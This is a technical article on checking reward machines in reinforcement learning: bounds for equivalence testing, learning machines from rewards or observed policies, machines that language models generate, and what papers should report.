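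A direct search gives a much smaller bound (own derivation). It extends the pair search for two reward machines to triples of an environment state and one state from each machine. From each triple, it follows only moves with positive probability and compares the two rewards. A shortest route to a difference never leaves the same triple twice, so it has at most |S| × n₁ × n₂ steps. For the office grid and two four-state machines, that is 1,728 steps. Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues also state a bound without an exponential for their learner. That bound comes to 4,320 steps here if the largest proposed DFA has four states (own calculation).

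The search requires both machines and a list of possible moves, so it suits an experiment in which the researchers wrote the true machine themselves. Xu and colleagues' driving experiment is an example. A car has to get from A to B through a residential area where the horizontal roads have priority. At an intersection, the car must not stop if it is on a priority road and must stop for exactly one time unit if it is on an ordinary road. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching B while obeying these rules.

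The algorithm reached optimal policies within 100,000 training steps. A hierarchical learner and Q-learning with a record of the events seen so far still received almost no reward after up to two million steps. Xu and colleagues show the final machine from one typical run. It differs from the true machine, but they report that the two are equivalent on all attainable traces.

Such a difference can arise from the way the labels are defined. One event means that the car stopped at an intersection, and another means that it ended the step on a priority road. Stopping does not move the car to another road, so both events can occur together only if the car was already on a priority road. The true machine also includes a transition for both events occurring while the car is on an ordinary road, which never happens, so no data can confirm or contradict that transition (own observation).

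The convergence theorem does not cover this experiment. The episodes had 100 steps, far fewer than the bound requires even for an environment with ten states. The program also replaced the search for the smallest machine, which is NP-complete, with a faster heuristic. The heuristic starts with a separate state for each prefix of the observed traces and merges states as long as the result still reproduces the data. It then sends any missing transition to an extra state with an arbitrary fixed reward. The reward on an unseen trace may therefore be only this arbitrary default.

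### When the building changes

Attainable-trace equivalence can fail when the environment changes. Suppose a robot walks down a corridor to the office (o) and has to pass the coffee machine on the way, where it picks up coffee (c). The true reward machine gives 1 for reaching the office with coffee and then ends the episode. In this building, c always comes before o, so a reward machine with a single non-terminal state that gives 1 for any {o} produces the same rewards. A learner that prefers small machines will choose it (own example).

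Now someone opens a door that leads from the starting point to the office in two steps. On the new trace { }, {o}, the learned machine outputs 0, 1 and the true machine outputs 0, 0. With γ = 0.9, the learned machine gives a discounted return of 0.9 for going through the door and 0.590 for the old route, so a robot that retrains with it will use the door and arrive without coffee.

More episodes in the old building could not have revealed the problem. Counting how often the training data used each transition of the learned machine would not reveal it either, because every successful episode used the transition for {o}. The designer has to check whether every trace attainable in the new building was also attainable in the old one. If so, the machines still agree. Changing the probability that the robot slips is therefore safe if that probability was already above 0 and below 1. A new door,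 object or action can create traces on which nobody has compared the machines (own derivation).

### Observed optimal policies

Sometimes the only evidence is the behaviour of an agent that already performs the task well. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, study an observer who knows how the environment works and sees its labels, but not the rewards or the machine's state. The observer also has what they call a prefix tree policy, which gives the probability that the agent takes each action, for every environment state and every attainable trace that leads there.

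The agent maximises its expected return plus a bonus for randomness in its choices. The optimal policy for this objective is unique and tries every action, but chooses better ones more often. Shehab and colleagues call two reward machines policy-equivalent in an environment if their optimal policies give the same prefix tree policy.

Two machines that are reward-sequence equivalent are also policy equivalent in this sense, because each action has the same value under both, so the agent chooses it with the same probability. The converse is false, because potential-based shaping changes the rewards but not the agent's choices.

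The definition is stricter than the one used so far in one respect, because it distinguishes machines whose rewards differ only in scale. If the bonus has a weight of 1 and the agent chooses once between rewards of 1 and 0, it chooses the reward of 1 about 73% of the time. Doubling both rewards raises that share to about 88%, although the better action does not change (own calculation).

To learn a machine, the program looks for pairs of traces after which the agent behaves differently in the same environment state. The two traces in a pair must lead to different machine states, because otherwise the agent would behave identically. The program searches for the smallest machine that separates all such pairs, and then for rewards that make the observed policy optimal. If the machine has at most u states, behaviour after traces of up to |S| × u² labels is enough to recover it up to policy equivalence.

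Traces much shorter than the bound can be enough. In a patrol task on a 16-cell grid with a four-state machine, the bound is 256 labels (own calculation), but traces of six labels determined the transitions. The search returned six solutions, all of which were the true machine with its states renamed.

A block-stacking task shows what this evidence leaves open. A robot arm moves three coloured blocks between three piles, which gives 60 arrangements. The arm should build arrangement a and then b, without passing through arrangement d in between. If it succeeds, the reward machine moves to a state that gives a reward of 1 forever. If it passes through d, it receives 0.2 once and the reward machine moves to a state that gives 0 forever.

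The agent's next action no longer affects its reward in either state, so it chooses among all actions with equal probability in both, even though the first outcome is worth 10 and the second 0.2 at a discount factor of 0.9 (own calculation). Using behaviour after traces of up to eight labels, the search found more than 1,000 consistent machine models (sets of transitions without rewards) with up to four machine states allowed. With at most three states, it found one model, apart from renaming.

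The smaller machine can merge success and failure into one final state because rewards belong to transitions. For example, it can give a reward of 10 on entering that state through b, 0.2 on entering it through d, and nothing afterwards (own derivation, assuming that the original reward of 1 starts on arrival at b). The agent then has the same preferences as before. However, marking the merged state as accepting would also accept the traces through d. A designer who wants to add another stage after success has no separate state to attach it to, just as the merged "carrying" state could no longer separate coffee from mail (own observation).

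In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026), the observer has even less information. It sees only the sequence of environment states and the agent's action probabilities, so the program has to learn the labels together with the machine. Policy equivalence applies to pairs of a machine and a labelling function. The sufficient length is still |S| × u². The program can also request extensions of particular trajectories instead of collecting all of them.

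The learned labels are only numbers, such as "event 3". Comparing the machine's accepted language with a formula's would be meaningless until someone matches these labels with events like "coffee picked up" (own observation). The learned labels may not distinguish the events that the formula mentions.

### Machines written by language models

Researchers who generate reward machines from task descriptions have judged them by their structure, by comparison with a reference machine and by the success of trained agents.

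*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model to write the reward machine, the code that detects its events and an instruction for each state. A second model criticises the result, and a person can also correct it. To compare models as generators, the paper uses another language model to score the correctness of machines for 1,000 grid-world tasks. Larger models did better, and some were better at writing machines than at writing the code for the events. The scoring model may overlook the same errors as the generator, and its score does not include a trace on which the machine goes wrong (own observation).

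Creus Castanyer and colleagues also trained agents with generated machines. The agents solved grid-world tasks on which the comparison methods made no progress, and one agent learned to mine a diamond in a Minecraft-like world. These results show that the machines helped, but they are weaker evidence that the machines describe the tasks correctly, because the agents also received the environment's own reward for reaching the goal. A machine that rewarded useful steps but had the wrong final condition could still have helped them (own observation).

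*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) compares generated reward machines with references written by experts. A language model names the events and then writes a machine for each of twelve tasks, with ten runs per task. The generated machine was "trace-equivalent" to the reference in 114 of 120 runs, and the other six machines were malformed. When the model received the experts' event names, all 120 machines matched the references.

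This is stronger evidence than a judge's score, since no well-formed machine differed from its reference. However, the results section does not define trace equivalence, which could mean that two machines accept the same traces or that they output the same rewards. The difference matters when the task is to visit three triangles in order repeatedly. That task has no natural end at which to accept a trace, so only the rewards show whether the machine is right (own observation).

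The success rates in the same paper measure how well a vision-language model can supply the labels from images. They do not test the generated machines, because Parac and colleagues trained the agents with the experts' versions. In one task, a robot arm has to close a drawer and a window and lock both. With the same reward machine, the arm succeeded in 53% of episodes using the model's labels and 97% using correct labels. A low success rate can therefore come from the labels even if the machine is correct.

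A faulty reward machine can also produce a high success rate. The table compares five altered reward machines with a reference that gives 1 for delivering coffee and ends the episode at a delivery or a broken decoration (own calculations, with γ = 0.9 and no time limit). The building has the two coffee machines from the earlier example. An agent delivers at step 13 if it uses the nearer one and at step 9 if it uses the farther one. No useful route passes a decoration, and waiting at a coffee machine produces {c} on every step. Success means that an agent that has learned the best policy makes a delivery by the reference's standard.

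| Change to the reference | States and transitions | Accepted traces | Rewards | Best behaviour | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equivalent copies of "carrying" | differ | same | same | same | 100% |
| 5 for a delivery instead of 1 | same | same | differ | same | 100% |
| Decorations ignored | differ | differ | differ | same | 100% |
| Additional 1 for the first coffee | same | same | differ | delivers at step 13 | 100% |
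| Additional 0.2 for every {c} | same | same | differ | never delivers | 0% |

Comparing the states and transitions wrongly flags the harmless copies and misses both changes that alter the best behaviour. Comparing accepted traces reveals only the missing rule about decorations. Measuring the success rate reveals only the last change. It doesn't reveal the missing rule, because nothing in this building tests it, or the slower route, because the coffee still arrives.

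Comparing rewards detects every change except the duplicate state, which does not affect rewards. One detected change, raising the reward from 1 to 5, is harmless, and the linear test for scaling and shaping can then confirm this, with k = 5. The test has no solution for the last two machines.

### What to report

A paper or a project that presents a learned or generated reward machine should state:

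- the reference machine or formula, who wrote it, and how its event names were matched with the generated ones;
- which equivalence was tested (accepted traces, rewards on all traces, rewards on attainable traces or optimal behaviour), and the rule for acceptance if the test used one;
- whether the test was a complete search or a sample of traces, with the longest trace tried and the shortest disagreement found;
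- the reward amounts, the payment rule, the discount factor and what happens at the end of an episode;
- for a machine learned from rewards or behaviour, the environment, the episode length and the limit on machine states;
- how many generated machines were malformed, and whether a person corrected any of them;
- whether the agents trained with the generated machine or with an expert's version, and whether they also received another reward;
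- the success rate by a criterion that does not use the generated machine, with both correct and predicted labels.
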